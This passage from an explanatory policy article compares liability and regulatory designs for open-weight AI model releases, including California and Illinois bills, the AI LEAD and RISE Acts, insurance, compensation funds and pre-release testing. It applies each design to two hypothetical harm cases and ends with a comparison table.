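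Nobody can reverse an open release, so the tests would have to happen before release and include copies with the safeguards removed. In Case B, a regulator might then have blocked the model or delayed it while software companies fixed their security holes. The tests would not help the patient in Case A, because Amodei's four areas for testing are cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research.

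American lawmakers have so far mostly preferred disclosure and audits to a power to block releases. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would add yearly outside audits for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature had passed it by the end of May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would require such audits twice a year.

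Business groups told California's legislators that the AI auditing industry is "virtually non-existent" and lacks common standards. That is a good reason to build up the profession before relying on it, as the final version of SB 813 is meant to do, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since requiring audits would create work for auditors. A harder problem is that an American regulator can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, or a criminal from downloading it.

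Kretschmer and colleagues prefer liability because companies can find ways around detailed rules, and because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose system in advance. Their argument applies well to Case A, where no regulator is likely to test every combination of medicines, but less well to Case B, where the releaser may be unable to pay for the worst outcome and can't withdraw the model afterwards. A legislature could therefore require tests for a few catastrophic dangers and leave other harms to the courts. Passing the tests shouldn't automatically defeat a lawsuit. Similarly, under the AI LEAD Act, a court can consider compliance with safety rules, but compliance isn't a complete defence.

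### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays, and on what condition | Free release | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer first | Whoever adapts the open model | Releaser mostly protected | App firm pays, if it can | Only the criminal is liable |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developer at fault or with a defective system; sometimes the deployer in its place | No exception | Claims against releaser and app firm | Claim possible if misuse was foreseeable |
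| Rules for each component | Reckless distributor, or business that failed to inquire | Depends on the component | App firm must check; releaser has more reason to disclose | Releaser liable if reckless |
| Ball's safe harbour | Certified developer pays for others' misuse only after serious misconduct | Eligible | Releaser probably still liable for its own error | Certified releaser usually protected |
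| California SB 813 (law) | Ordinary rules; an audit is evidence | Same as paid | Audit may help the releaser | Audit may help the releaser |
| RISE Act (bill) | Professional, if the developer made its disclosures | Eligible | No immunity, as no professional was involved | No effect |
| Chinese scholars' draft | Releaser, with less or no liability if well governed | Favoured | Releaser's liability may shrink | Releaser's liability may shrink |
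| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer of a very costly model that took too little care | No exception | Little or no effect | State might sue if the model was covered |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, once the releaser is liable | May be unaffordable | Makes damages easier to collect | Same, if the patients can identify the model |
| Compensation fund | Contributing companies, without proof of fault | Needs money from elsewhere | Pays the patient | Pays even if nobody finds the criminal |
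| Testing before release | Nobody; the aim is prevention | Tests must come before publication | Little effect | Might block or delay the model |
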